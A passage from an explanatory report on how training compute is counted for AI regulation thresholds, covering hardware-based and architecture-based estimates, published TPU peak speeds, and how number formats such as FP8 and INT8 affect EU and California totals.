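The European Commission defines N as the number of "GPUs or other hardware units", so the formula covers Google's TPUs and other in-house chips without changes. H has to be the peak performance for the number format the developer trained in. U is usually between 20% and 60% for language models, according to Erben and colleagues.

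One of the Commission's own examples shows how much can depend on U. Training an image generator with a billion parameters took 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. The Commission assumed a peak of 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and a utilization of 50%, and got about 10^23 operations. This was one of eight estimates it used to justify the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. At 40% utilization, the total would have been 8.6 × 10^22, below the threshold.

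### A run on 40,000 chips

Suppose a developer trains a model on 40,000 in-house chips for 100 days. Each chip has a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s, and utilization is 40%. There are 86,400 seconds in a day, so the chips run for 8.64 × 10^6 seconds:

40,000 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 1.38 × 10^26

The run performs about 1.38 × 10^24 operations a day. It passes the EU threshold of 10^25 after about 7 days and California's threshold of 10^26 after about 72. The architecture formula would give the same total for a model with 600 billion active parameters and 38.4 trillion training tokens.

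The developer knows how many chips it used and for how long, and if it designed the chips, it also knows their peak speed. Utilization is the input most open to doubt, and the total is proportional to it:

| Utilization | Total after 100 days | Days to reach 10^25 | Days to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6.9 × 10^25 | 14 | Not reached |
| 30% | 1.04 × 10^26 | 10 | 96 |
| 40% | 1.38 × 10^26 | 7 | 72 |
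| 50% | 1.73 × 10^26 | 6 | 58 |
| 60% | 2.07 × 10^26 | 5 | 48 |

The total stays below California's threshold only if utilization is under about 29%, which is low but within the usual range. It stays below the EU threshold only if utilization is under 3% for the whole 100 days. Nobody would run 40,000 chips at such low utilization, so the developer can be sure that the total exceeds the EU threshold long before it has an exact count.

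In real runs, the number of chips often changes. The European Commission tells providers to apply the formula separately to each period with a constant number of chips and add up the results. If the developer in the example had only 20,000 chips for the first 20 days, that period would contribute 1.4 × 10^25 operations and the other 80 days would contribute 1.11 × 10^26, for a total of about 1.24 × 10^26.

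A developer may also train on more than one type of chip, which is quite likely for a company that designs a new generation every year or two. Under the guidelines, the developer averages the peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. If 10,000 of the 40,000 chips were an older type with half the peak speed, the average would be 8.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s, and the total for 100 days would be 1.21 × 10^26 FLOP.

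The average is exact only if both types ran for the same time at the same utilization. If the new chips ran at 35% utilization and the old ones at 50%, counting the two types separately gives 1.12 × 10^26 operations. Multiplying the average peak by the average utilization gives 1.17 × 10^26, which is about 4% too high because the faster chips had the lower utilization. A developer can avoid this error by counting each type separately.

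### How well the two counts agree

The two methods should give roughly the same answer when all the inputs are known. Erben and colleagues compared them for 23 models in Epoch AI's database whose developers had disclosed enough information for both. The estimates correlated well, with an R² of 0.897 (1 would be a perfect fit), but differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, give or take 0.68. Erben and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the estimates differed by at most a factor of two, even when the researchers had to guess some inputs.

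A gap of that size can determine whether a law applies. If the hardware-based count for the 40,000-chip run is 1.38 × 10^26 and the architecture-based count is lower by a factor of 1.4, the latter is 9.9 × 10^25, just under California's threshold.

Close agreement can also be misleading, because the two counts may not be independent. Developers often measure utilization by multiplying the number of tokens the model processes per second by 6P, which gives operations per second, and dividing by the chips' combined peak speed. If they put this utilization into the hardware formula, the number of chips, the seconds and the peak speed cancel, and the result is 6PD again. The hardware-based count is an independent check only if the utilization comes from another source, such as the chips' activity counters.

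Neither method gives the exact number of operations. Erben and colleagues point out that the chip's drivers, instruction set and compiler (the software that translates a program into instructions for the chip) can all affect how many operations the chip actually performs.

### Secrecy and legal exclusions

The architecture-based count requires the number of active parameters and training tokens. Developers tend to guard both, because these numbers would help a competitor copy the model. The hardware-based count uses the number of chips, the length of the run and the utilization, which are usually less sensitive and reveal little about how the developer trained the model. A developer might therefore be more willing to show them to a regulator.

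The architecture-based count is better suited to laws that include some operations and exclude others, because it produces a separate figure for each activity and a developer can leave out the excluded ones. The hardware-based count can't separate activities without records of which job ran where. Erben and colleagues say a developer could run the excluded work on separate hardware, but this might slow training because the two sets of chips would have to exchange data.

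Recomputation is the hardest case to exclude from a hardware count. The Commission's guidelines and the Frontier Model Forum both leave it out, and 6PD never includes it. But the chips perform the repeated operations in the middle of the backward pass, so using separate hardware would not keep them out of a count of everything the chips did.

Neither count works well for private synthetic data that the developer buys. The architecture-based count needs the size of the seller's model and the number of discarded samples, and the hardware-based count needs the records of the seller's chips.

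### Which method to use

Despite these problems, Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware-based count as the main method for regulators. They say it is simple, works for any training technique, and protects trade secrets. But they say only the architecture-based count is detailed enough for rules that treat techniques differently, and they advised against writing such rules. The Commission wrote several exclusions into the EU total anyway, so by their reasoning the architecture-based count is now the better method for that total.

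In an annex on measurement, the study recommends doing both counts and taking their harmonic mean, which is twice the product of the two figures divided by their sum. When the two figures differ, the harmonic mean is lower than the ordinary average. For totals of 1.38 × 10^26 and 9.9 × 10^25, it is about 1.15 × 10^26, which would put the model above California's threshold.

Averaging the two figures makes sense if both contain random errors of about the same size. It makes less sense if one figure is too high for a known reason, such as recomputation, because averaging removes only part of that error. A developer whose two counts differ by a factor of 1.4 would do better to find out why. The study partly supports this, since it recommends a more detailed calculation when the hardware-based estimate is far from 6PD. The Commission didn't adopt the harmonic mean.

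The Frontier Model Forum calls the architecture-based count "more precise and often preferable" but considers both methods valid. It suggests that companies might start with a rough hardware-based estimate to find the models near a threshold, and do the more precise count only for those. This seems sensible. A developer that knows all the inputs should calculate its official figure from the architecture, phase by phase, and use the hardware-based count to check that it hasn't missed anything, since the chips' records would include a training phase it forgot to list.

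An outsider who knows none of the inputs can usually estimate compute better from the hardware, because the hardware inputs have narrower limits. Utilization is rarely outside 20–60%, Erben and colleagues put a typical frontier run at two to four months, and the number of chips can't exceed what the company's data centers hold. A guess at either the parameter count or the token count of a secret model could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

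Suppose the outsider learns only that a company trained a model on 40,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s. A 60-day run at 20% utilization would take 4.1 × 10^25 operations, and a 120-day run at 60% would take six times as many, 2.5 × 10^26. The outsider can be fairly confident that the model is above the EU threshold, but can't tell whether it is above California's.

### Guidance, but no standard

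The Frontier Model Forum's guidance is the closest thing to a shared industry method. It leaves recomputation and discarded versions of a model out of the compute count. If a system contains several models and the developer trains them together, even briefly, they count as one model and their compute is added up. Models that are never trained together, such as a chatbot and a separate safety filter, each have their own total. The Forum also wants developers to report only the best variant of each foundation model in a six-month period, even if several variants exceed the threshold. That would save a lot of paperwork, but it would give developers considerable freedom to decide which variant is best.

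The guidance is voluntary, and it comes from companies that the thresholds apply to. It doesn't mention synthetic data, distillation or reinforcement learning by name, so a developer that followed it closely would still have to decide for itself how to count much of its post-training.

No formal standard for counting training operations appears to have come out in 2025 or 2026. The closest is ISO/IEC's *Guidance on machine learning model training efficiency optimization* (June 2026), which covers how to make training faster and cheaper. In September 2025, the engineering association IEEE approved a project for a standard on the carbon emissions of training, the *Standard for Assessment Method for Carbon Emission Measurement of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*. It might require some of the records used to count operations, such as how long the chips ran, but it wouldn't settle how many operations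 they performed.

Industry groups pointed out this gap before the Commission finished its guidelines. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, warned that companies' figures might not be comparable without a standard method. It asked the Commission to support international work on such a method and accept robust estimates in the meantime. The Commission accepted estimates by leaving the choice of method to providers.

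The Commission could still impose a common method. The AI Act lets it adopt delegated acts "to detail measurement and calculation methodologies" so that providers' documentation is comparable and verifiable (myctrl.tools, *Article 53.5*). So far it seems to have focused on energy. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a consultation on measuring AI models' energy use and emissions, which could lead to a measurement framework under the Act.

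For now, the EU collects some of the inputs to both counts and asks each provider to explain its method. Companies that follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) commit to documenting their models and giving the AI Office the relevant parts of that documentation when it asks. The code's *Model Documentation Form* has fields for the total number of parameters, amount of training data, length of training and chip-days for each type of chip. The provider also enters the total number of operations, to at least two significant figures, and describes how it measured or estimated that total.

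The form has no field for active parameters, so an official can't reliably apply 6PD to a mixture-of-experts model without asking for more information. It has no field for utilization either, but an official who knows the chip's peak speed can calculate it from the other entries. For the 40,000-chip run, the provider would enter 4 million chip-days and 1.4 × 10^26 operations. With a peak of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip, utilization works out to about 41%, which is plausible. If the provider had entered 4 × 10^25 operations for the same chip-days, utilization would work out to about 12%, and the official would have good reason to ask why.

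## Where per-chip peak speeds come from

An official who checks a provider's entries in this way needs a peak speed for each type of chip. Google supplies that number for TPUs. A chip's designer calculates the peak, rather than measuring it, from the number of arithmetic units on the chip and the clock rate (cycles per second), assuming that every unit is busy on every cycle.

An error in the peak speed matters most to outsiders, because they have to assume a utilization rate. In a developer's own count, the error cancels out if the developer calculated utilization from the same peak figure.

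### Multiply-add units, times two, times the clock

A TPU does nearly all its arithmetic in matrix multiply units. Each one is a square grid of small circuits, called a systolic array. The chip loads a block of parameters into the grid, one per circuit, and then streams input values across it. On each clock cycle, every circuit multiplies an input by its parameter, adds the product to a running sum from the circuit above, and passes the sum down. A multiply-add counts as two operations, the same convention as in the 6PD formula, so:

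peak throughput = multiply-add units × 2 × clock rate

TPU v4 is the best generation for a worked example, because Google has published every input. Jouppi, Kurian and colleagues (2023), in *TPU v4*, a paper by the chip's designers, describe two large processors per chip, called TensorCores. Each has four matrix multiply units of 128 × 128 circuits, and the clock runs at 1,050 MHz:

2 × 4 × 128 × 128 = 131,072 multiply-add units

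131,072 × 2 × 1.05 × 10^9 = 2.75 × 10^14 FLOP/s

This matches the 275 trillion FLOP/s that Google quotes for the chip. The figure leaves out the two vector units, which handle smaller jobs such as rescaling values between layers. They have 4,096 circuits in total and would add about 4 trillion FLOP/s, or less than 2%, if each circuit performed one operation per cycle.

The formula can also give a chip's clock rate from its peak speed and number of multiply-add units. TPU v5p has as many of these units as TPU v4 and a peak of 459 trillion FLOP/s, so its clock must run at about 1.75 GHz, although Google's documentation doesn't give a clock rate.

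The same check fails for Ironwood, the seventh generation. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) lists four 256 × 256 grids for BF16, a 16-bit format, and four 512 × 512 grids for FP8, an 8-bit format. With the peak speeds in the same table, these imply clocks of 4.4 GHz for BF16 and 2.2 GHz for FP8. A chip would normally run at about the same clock in both formats, so the grids are probably counted differently in the two entries. The lower clock is more believable because it is closer to v5p's 1.75 GHz, and eight BF16 grids instead of four would also give 2.2 GHz.

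Before that paper came out, the chip analysts at xpu.pub inferred a clock of only 1.1 GHz. In effect, they assumed eight FP8 grids, where Google later listed four. Anyone who estimated the peak from the right clock and eight grids would have gotten twice the correct figure. So outsiders can confirm TPU v4's peak from its published design, but for Ironwood they must rely on Google's stated peak and on tests by customers.

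### Who publishes peaks, and how far to trust them

The best place to start is Google Cloud's customer documentation, in particular the *TPU v4*, *TPU v5p* and *TPU7x (Ironwood)* pages. Each gives an official peak speed per chip and names the number format. Customers choose chips partly on these figures, so Google has a commercial reason to get them right. The pages don't give clock rates, and the two newer pages leave out INT8, an 8-bit whole-number format.

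Google's architecture papers fill some of these gaps, but late, because the company's engineers traditionally write about a chip only after it is running production work. TPU v4 went into production in 2020, and the paper with the worked example's figures came out in 2023. The 2026 paper covers five generations of training chips but gives no clock rates.

At Hot Chips, a yearly meeting of chip designers, Jouppi and Swing (2023) said that TPU v4's 275 trillion FLOP/s is for multiplying in BF16 and adding in 32-bit precision (*A Machine Learning Supercomputer With An Optically Reconfigurable Interconnect and Embeddings Support*).

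Google also records peak speeds in its open-source software. The *TPU Hardware Reference* in the manual for JAX, a Google programming library, lists the values in the library's code for every TPU generation from v2 to Ironwood, including INT8 peaks that the cloud documentation omits. *How to Think About TPUs*, a chapter of Google DeepMind's guide *How To Scale Your Model*, covers much of the same material for engineers who need quick estimates.

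Both are less accurate than the architecture papers. They put TPU v3 at 140 trillion FLOP/s per chip, while the papers give 123 trillion. TPU v3 has 65,536 multiply-add units and a published clock of 940 MHz, which works out to 123 trillion, so 140 trillion is about 14% too high. The guide also rounds TPU v5p's 459 trillion up to 500 trillion in its text, which is fine for its purpose but would add 9% to a legal count.

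MLPerf, an industry benchmark, is independent of Google but doesn't measure peak speed. Companies report how many minutes their systems take to train a set of standard models. IEEE Spectrum's *Here's how Google's TPU v4 AI chip stacked up in training tests* reported that 256 TPU v4 chips trained BERT, an early language model, in 1.82 minutes. Someone who knew how many operations the training took could calculate the speed the chips reached, and their peak must be at least that high. But a faster MLPerf result doesn't necessarily mean a higher peak. Jouppi and colleagues point out that Nvidia's A100 has a peak 13% higher than TPU v4's, yet TPU v4 was 15% to 67% faster on two MLPerf tests with the same number of chips.

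Cloud customers can test a chip more directly by timing a large matrix multiplication. Google Cloud links to a small benchmark program for Ironwood, and many people could run such a test. *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) reports nearly 100 TPU customers, some of whom now have the chips in their own data centers.

Such tests are better at catching a published peak that is too low than one that is too high. No chip can run faster than its true peak, so a customer who measured 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP/s on a chip with a published peak of 2.3 × 10^15 would show that the published figure is too low. A slower result is weak evidence that the published peak is too high, because real work always runs below the peak. Regulators should worry more about a peak that is too low, since it can make a model seem to be under a threshold.

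Epoch AI's hardware database and analysts' reports are secondary sources. They make it easy to compare many chips, but each value is only as reliable as the page or estimate it came from. The Next Platform's *With “Ironwood” TPU, Google Pushes The AI Accelerator To The Floor* marks its own estimates in red. StorageReview's *Google Ironwood TPU* puts INT8 and FP8 in a single row and gives 918 trillion for TPU v5p. That figure is correct for INT8, but Google's FP8 figure is 459 trillion, so a reader who used the row for an FP8 run would double the count.

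The same order of authority applies to other companies' in-house chips. Amazon rents out its Trainium chips, so customers can test them as they can TPUs. It rates Trainium2 at about 670 trillion FLOP/s in BF16. Microsoft and Meta mostly keep their chips for their own services, so outsiders have to rely on what the companies publish. Microsoft announced its Maia 100 chip in November 2023 and, at the Hot Chips conference the following August, gave its BF16 peak as about 800 trillion FLOP/s. Meta rates the second generation of its MTIA chip at about 177 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit formats. Meta built that chip to run recommendation models, so it should matter little when counting the compute used to train large language models.

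### Peak speeds from TPU v4 to the eighth generation

The table gives Google's figures in trillions of operations per second per chip. A pod is the largest group of chips that Google links directly together, and a dash means the table's sources give no figure.

| Chip | BF16 | FP8 | INT8 | FP4 | Chips per pod |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TPU v4 | 275 | – | 275 | – | 4,096 |
| TPU v5e | 197 | – | 394 | – | 256 |
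| TPU v5p | 459 | 459 | 918 | – | 8,960 |
| TPU v6e (Trillium) | 918 | 918 | 1,840 | – | 256 |
| TPU7x (Ironwood) | 2,307 | 4,614 | – | – | 9,216 |
| TPU 8t | – | – | – | 12,600 | 9,600 |
| TPU 8i | – | – | – | 10,100 | 1,152 |

The BF16 and FP8 figures come from Google Cloud's documentation, except TPU v5e's, which comes from JAX. The INT8 figures for chips after TPU v4 also come from JAX. The TPU v5p INT8 figure is doubled because JAX lists peaks per TensorCore and that chip has two. The FP4 (4-bit) figures come from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), a post on Google Cloud's blog.

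TPU v5p and Trillium have the same peak speed in FP8 as in BF16 because they lack native FP8 arithmetic. Ironwood was the first TPU to have it, according to the survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026).

Google has announced four eighth-generation chips. TPU 8t is for large-scale training, and TPU 8i is for running models and for reinforcement learning. In November 2026 Google added TPU 8tx, for confidential work, and TPU 8i Max. Google Cloud's product page, *Tensor Processing Units*, still listed all four as "coming soon" that month, so Ironwood was the newest TPU that customers could generally rent. The page gives no peak speed for TPU 8tx and describes TPU 8i Max as having double the compute of TPU 8i, which would be about 20,200 trillion operations per second in FP4.

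### A headline in the fastest format

Gupta and Mugazambi give a peak for TPU 8t only in FP4, though a developer may well train in BF16 or FP8. They write that FP4 doubles the throughput of the matrix units, so the FP8 peak is probably about 6,300 trillion FLOP/s. If BF16 runs at half the FP8 rate, as on Ironwood, its peak is about 3,150 trillion FLOP/s. Using the FP4 peak for a BF16 run would then overstate the total compute by a factor of four.

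Comparisons between generations have the same problem. Google Cloud says on its product page that a TPU 8t pod has nearly three times the compute of the previous generation. The pod's 9,600 chips, at 12.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s each in FP4, total 121 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which is 2.8 times an Ironwood pod's 42.5 × 10^18 FLOP/s in FP8. If both pods are measured in FP8, the improvement is probably about 1.4 times. At Hot Chips, Google (2025) presented Ironwood as having more than ten times the compute of TPU v5p. That is true in FP8, but the ratio in BF16 is five.

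Some published peak speeds have a missing or doubtful number format. When Google announced TPU v4 in 2021, it said that a pod exceeded one exaflop (10^18 FLOP/s). Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils fourth generation TPU AI chip* guessed that this was for 32-bit numbers, but the documentation now gives the pod's peak for BF16 or INT8. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives a pod of 1,152 TPU 8i chips a peak of 11.6 exaflops in FP8, or 10.1 × 10^15 FLOP/s per chip. Google labels the same per-chip figure as FP4. Either one of the labels is wrong or the chip is equally fast in both formats. Until Google publishes a full table, TPU 8i's FP8 peak is uncertain by a factor of two.

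### Chips, cores and chiplets

A peak speed is only useful with a count of the same unit, and Google's sources use several units. Its documentation lists peak speeds per chip, while JAX lists them per TensorCore, so JAX's figure for a two-core chip is half as large. Some slices, the groups of chips that a customer rents, are named after their number of cores. For example, a "v4-8" slice has eight cores but four chips.

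Outside users sometimes get this wrong. *Performance Benchmarking of Tensor Trains for accelerated Quantum-Inspired Homogenization* (2025), which compares processors on a simulation method, gives a v4-8 slice a peak of 275 trillion FLOP/s. The slice has four chips with a combined peak of 1,100 trillion FLOP/s, so the figure is too low by a factor of four, unless the researchers meant one chip.

This mistake is easier to make with Ironwood. Each Ironwood chip consists of two smaller pieces of silicon, called chiplets, with one TensorCore on each. JAX lists each chiplet as a separate device, so a machine with four Ironwood chips appears to have eight. On TPU v4 and v5p, the software normally combines a chip's two cores into one device. A script that counts devices would therefore give the right number of chips for a v5p run but twice the right number for an Ironwood run.

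Suppose a developer trains a model in BF16 on 20,000 Ironwood chips for 60 days at 40% utilization:

20,000 × 5.184 × 10^6 × 2.307 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 9.6 × 10^25

This is just under California's threshold of 10^26. If someone read the log's 40,000 devices as 40,000 chips, the total would be 1.9 × 10^26, well over the threshold. If they counted the chips correctly but took the peak from JAX's table, the total would be 4.8 × 10^25.

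The next generation may raise a similar problem, because TPU 8i Max puts two chips on one package, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security*. "Chips" in a record could then mean either the packages or the pieces of silicon inside them, and the peak speed would have to be for the same unit.

### Dense and sparse peaks

Some chips can skip multiplications by zero if the zeros follow a fixed pattern. Their makers often quote a higher peak for this case, called the sparse peak, alongside the ordinary dense peak. Nvidia's A100 has a dense BF16 peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s and a sparse one of 624 trillion. For Amazon's Trainium2, the sparse BF16 peak is almost four times the dense one.

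Developers normally train language models with dense arithmetic, so calculating from a chip's sparse peak overstates training compute by a factor of two for most chips that have a sparse peak, and by nearly four for Trainium2. The sparse figure also counts operations that the chip skips.

TPU peaks appear to be dense. This is certain for TPU v4, because its number of multiply-add units and clock rate account for its peak of 275 trillion operations per second. Google's documentation doesn't list separate sparse peaks for later generations. A commenter on TechPowerUp's forum assumed that Ironwood's advertised peak was sparse because companies tend to advertise their highest number. Halving the peak on that assumption would halve the training compute counted.

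Ironwood has four SparseCores, small processors that Google designed to look up scattered entries in large tables, mainly for recommendation models. Despite their name, they don't skip zeros in matrix multiplications, and the peaks in the table above don't depend on them.

### Pod totals and falling clocks

Announcements often give the speed of a whole pod, and dividing that by the wrong number of chips can produce a large error. In 2021, Data Center Knowledge's *Google More Than Doubles Its AI Chip Performance with TPU V4* reported that a pod of about 500 chips could reach one exaflop, but the pod had 4,096 chips. Dividing by 500 gives 2,000 trillion FLOP/s per chip, about seven times the true peak.

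Smaller errors come from confusing the number of chips in a pod with the number a job can use. A full TPU v5p pod has 8,960 chips, but Google Cloud lets a single job use at most 6,144 of them. Dividing the pod's 4.1 exaflops by 6,144 gives a per-chip peak that is 45% too high. A TPU 8i pod connects up to 1,152 chips, of which at most 1,024 are active, so the same mistake makes the peak about 12% too high.

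Spare chips also affect the chip count in the formula. Jouppi and colleagues explain that an Ironwood pod can run four jobs of 2,048 chips each and keep 1,024 chips in reserve to replace any that fail. Counting the whole pod as in use would overstate the total by 12.5%.

The clock rate can also fall below the one used to calculate the peak. Nvidia's figure for the A100 assumes the chip's highest clock, 1,410 MHz. When Google's engineers ran BERT on A100s for the TPU v4 paper, the clock averaged 1,280 MHz because Nvidia's software was limiting the power. At that clock, the peak is about 283 trillion FLOP/s instead of 312 trillion, a drop of 9%. Jouppi and Swing say that Google gave TPU v4 a high enough power limit to prevent such slowdowns. Ironwood, though, can change its voltage and clock rate as it runs.

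A falling clock speed can cause an error when someone records only how busy the matrix units were, because a unit that is busy on half its cycles does less work per second when the cycles are slower. If the developer measured utilization against the published peak, the utilization figure already includes the slowdown, and adjusting the peak as well would count it twice.

### Chips with no published peak

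Google can train on a chip before anyone outside the company has a specification for it. TPU v4 was in production in 2020, but Google didn't announce it until May 2021. Analysts sometimes describe a chip before it is announced, as SemiAnalysis' *TPUv5e* did with a larger TPU v5, code-named Viperfish, but an analyst's description is weak evidence for a legal count. Google has published an FP4 peak for TPU 8t, but customers can't yet rent the chip and test it. Google could already be training its own models on it.

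Extrapolating from older chips doesn't help much. The BF16 peak rose 1.7 times from TPU v4 to TPU v5p and five times from TPU v5p to Ironwood. Extrapolating from the first increase would have put Ironwood at about 770 trillion FLOP/s, a third of its actual peak.

A regulator would do better to ask the developer for the inputs to the formula: the number of multiply-add units for each format, the clock rate and whether it varies, and what the company's records count as one chip. With these, an official could redo the calculation that works for TPU v4 and see why the published numbers for Ironwood are inconsistent. The developer may consider the design secret, but the regulator wouldn't have to publish it.

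The official could also ask for a timed test. Multiplying two 16,384 × 16,384 matrices takes 2 × 16,384³, or about 8.8 × 10^12, operations. A TPU v4 would need at least 32 milliseconds in BF16. If a new chip finished in 4 milliseconds, its peak would have to be at least 2.2 × 10^15 FLOP/s. The test should repeat the multiplication for several minutes so that the chip warms up and its clock settles. The test requires no knowledge of the chip's design, but it gives only a lower limit on peak speed, and the official would have to trust that the developer hadn't slowed the chip down.

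If the developer won't disclose the peak at all, the regulator can instead use the architecture-based count, which doesn't require it. But the hardware records could then no longer serve as a full check. Although they would still show how many chips ran and for how long, nobody outside the company could convert those chip-days into a number of operations.

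## How number formats change the count

A hardware-based count requires knowing which number format the developer used, as well as the run's chip-days and the maker's full list of peak speeds. A wrong guess about the format can change the count by a factor of two or four. Some formats aren't floating-point, so the format also affects which operations count toward the EU threshold.

### What the bits are for

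A floating-point number has a sign, a fraction that holds its digits and an exponent that sets its scale. A number format divides a fixed number of bits among these parts. Giving more bits to the exponent widens the range of values but leaves fewer for the fraction, which makes the steps between values coarser.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | Largest value | Distinct values from 1 up to 2 |
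|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 | 8 | 23 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 8.4 million |
| BF16 | 8 | 7 | 3.4 × 10^38 | 128 |
| FP8, finer version | 4 | 3 | 448 | 8 |
| FP8, wider version | 5 | 2 | 57,344 | 4 |
| FP4 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 2 |
| INT8 | – | – | 127 | 1 |

BF16 is FP32 with 16 of the fraction bits cut off. It keeps FP32's range but loses most of its precision, a loss that neural networks tolerate well. FP4 has only 15 distinct values, including zero.

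INT8 has no exponent. It covers the whole numbers from −128 to 127, as SemiAnalysis' *Neural Network Quantization and Number* explains. A model's parameters are mostly small fractions, so software divides each group of them by a shared scale factor to store them in INT8. If the largest parameter in a group is 0.5, the scale factor is 0.5/127, and a parameter of 0.2 rounds to 51. FP8 and FP4 also need scale factors because their ranges are narrow.

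Multiplying numbers with fewer bits takes less circuitry. A BF16 multiplier combines two 8-bit fractions (the seven stored bits and a leading 1 that the format leaves out). The more precise version of FP8 combines two 4-bit fractions, which takes about a quarter of the circuitry. The reduction for the whole chip is smaller, because the circuits that add up the products still use many bits. Memory and wiring can also deliver twice as many 8-bit numbers per second as 16-bit ones. Erben and colleagues say that halving the number of bits typically doubles the speed.

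The doubling depends on the chip's design, though. Trillium, for example, is no faster in FP8 than in BF16. A developer could store numbers in FP8 on Trillium to save memory, but the count should still use the BF16 peak, because the peak should match the format the chip multiplies in.

### The equal-counting rule

Under the European Commission's guidelines, providers should count all operations equally, "independently of floating-point precision". An FP4 multiplication counts as much as an FP32 one, whichever method the provider uses.

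The earlier example of 40,000 chips running for 100 days had a BF16 peak of 10^15 FLOP/s per chip and 40% utilization, and came to 1.38 × 10^26 operations. If the developer trains in FP8 at twice the peak and the same utilization, the count doubles:

40,000 × 8.64 × 10^6 × 2 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 2.76 × 10^26

The run would then pass California's threshold after about 36 days instead of 72. In FP4, at four times the BF16 peak, it would pass after 18 days, and the run's total would be 5.5 × 10^26 operations.

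These totals are higher because the chips do more training in the same time. If the developer keeps the model and the data the same, the count doesn't change, because the architecture-based count has no term for the number format. Training a model with 600 billion active parameters on 38.4 trillion tokens takes 1.38 × 10^26 operations in any format, and using FP8 only shortens the run to 50 days.

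Assuming equal utilization is optimistic, because doubling the speed of multiplication doesn't shorten the time that chips spend on other work, such as exchanging data. In *Scaling FP8 Training to Trillion-Token LLMs* (2024), Fishman and colleagues got at most about 34% more throughput from FP8 than from BF16 on Intel's Gaudi 2 chips. With that gain, utilization in the example would fall from 40% to about 27% of the FP8 peak, and the 100-day total would be 1.85 × 10^26.

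DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) has enough detail to check this on a large run. The model has 37 billion active parameters, and pre-training used 14.8 trillion tokens and 2.66 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s. That works out to 3.3 × 10^24 operations, or about 3.4 × 10^14 per second for each chip. Utilization was therefore 17% of the chip's FP8 peak of about 2 × 10^15 FLOP/s, or 35% of its BF16 peak. The developer would get the correct total by multiplying either percentage by its own peak, but multiplying the 35% by the FP8 peak would double the count.

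The format also changes cost estimates. Clark's *What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* estimates that 10^26 operations on Nvidia H100s would cost about $69 million, assuming FP8, 40% utilization and $2 per chip-hour. At the same utilization in BF16, the cost would be about $140 million. The difference in format may also explain why Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million looked low. Their estimate implies about 70% of the H100's 16-bit peak, or a plausible 35% of its FP8 peak.

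### Integer training under the legal texts

TPUs can use INT8 for training as well as for running finished models, and Google has published a software library for INT8 training called Accurate Quantized Training. The chip multiplies scaled whole numbers and adds the products as whole numbers. The software then multiplies each sum by the scale factors to convert it back to floating-point. No court or regulator appears to have decided how to count this computation, so what follows is an interpretation of the legal texts.

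California's SB 53 is easier to apply because it counts "integer or floating-point operations", so INT8 training counts in full. A court would almost certainly add the two types together, since the statute refers to a single "quantity of computing power", but the "or" leaves a small doubt. This would matter if the developer of the 1.38 × 10^26 model did two of the three matrix multiplications for each layer in INT8 and the third, which calculates how to adjust the parameters, in BF16. The run would then have 9.2 × 10^25 integer operations and 4.6 × 10^25 floating-point operations, neither of which exceeds 10^26 alone.

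Read literally, the California text also covers the integer arithmetic that chips use to track memory addresses and loops. This hardly changes the count for a TPU, because one instruction can trigger millions of multiplications.

Executive Order 14110 used the same phrase, including for a speed (Federal Register, 2023). A proposed reporting rule for cloud companies was to cover training runs above 10^26 operations on clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 "integer or floating-point operations per second". The order named no format. The 40,000 chips in the example have a combined peak of 4 × 10^19 operations per second in BF16, 8 × 10^19 in FP8 and 1.6 × 10^20 in FP4, so they would have met the speed condition only if their peak was measured in FP4.

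The EU text is harder to apply to INT8. Article 51(2) of the EU AI Act measures computation "in floating point operations", and Article 3 defines one as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Multiplying two whole numbers doesn't involve a floating-point number, so on a literal reading INT8 multiplications don't count. The run that mixes INT8 and BF16 would then have an EU total of 4.6 × 10^25, which is still over the threshold. If the developer did all three multiplications in INT8 and the remaining floating-point work were 1% of the total, the EU count would be only 1.4 × 10^24. That model would be above California's threshold but far below the EU's, even though the EU's is ten times lower.

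The binding text would support a provider who argued for this. The provider could add that the US order already mentioned integers when the EU adopted its Act in June 2024, so the legislators could have done the same. Heim had recommended in April 2024 that the EU say "operations" for this reason and to match the US wording.

The Commission would have good grounds for counting integer operations. The threshold is meant to find highly capable models, and a model doesn't become less capable because its multiplications used whole numbers. The Commission's approved formula, 6PD, gives the same total for an INT8 run as for a BF16 one. The Commission's list of work that providers can leave out doesn't mention integer arithmetic.

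The definition may also cover some INT8 training. It describes floating-point numbers as typically represented by "an integer of fixed precision scaled by an integer exponent". An INT8 number fits that description fairly well if its scale factor is a power of two, but not if the factor is arbitrary. In the power-of-two case, a group of numbers shares one exponent instead of each number storing its own.

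The Commission would probably count INT8 training, and a provider that left it out would take a considerable risk. If the Commission lost the argument in court, it could still designate the model based on its capabilities. It might also be able to add a threshold for integer operations under its power to amend the thresholds, but that power doesn't let it rewrite the definition in Article 3.

Counting every "assignment" literally would mean including each time the chip writes a floating-point number to memory, because an assignment stores a value. Neither of the Commission's two formulas counts these writes, and nobody else seems to either.

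Lawyers often overlook these differences. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) keeps the statute's reference to integers. But *Beyond FLOPs* (Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, 2026), a survey of compute thresholds, uses "FLOPs" for both the EU and California, and defines a FLOP as a basic calculation between two numbers, which would include integers. The now-abandoned US export rule on model weights counted "computational operations", which avoided the question, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*.

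### Several formats in one run

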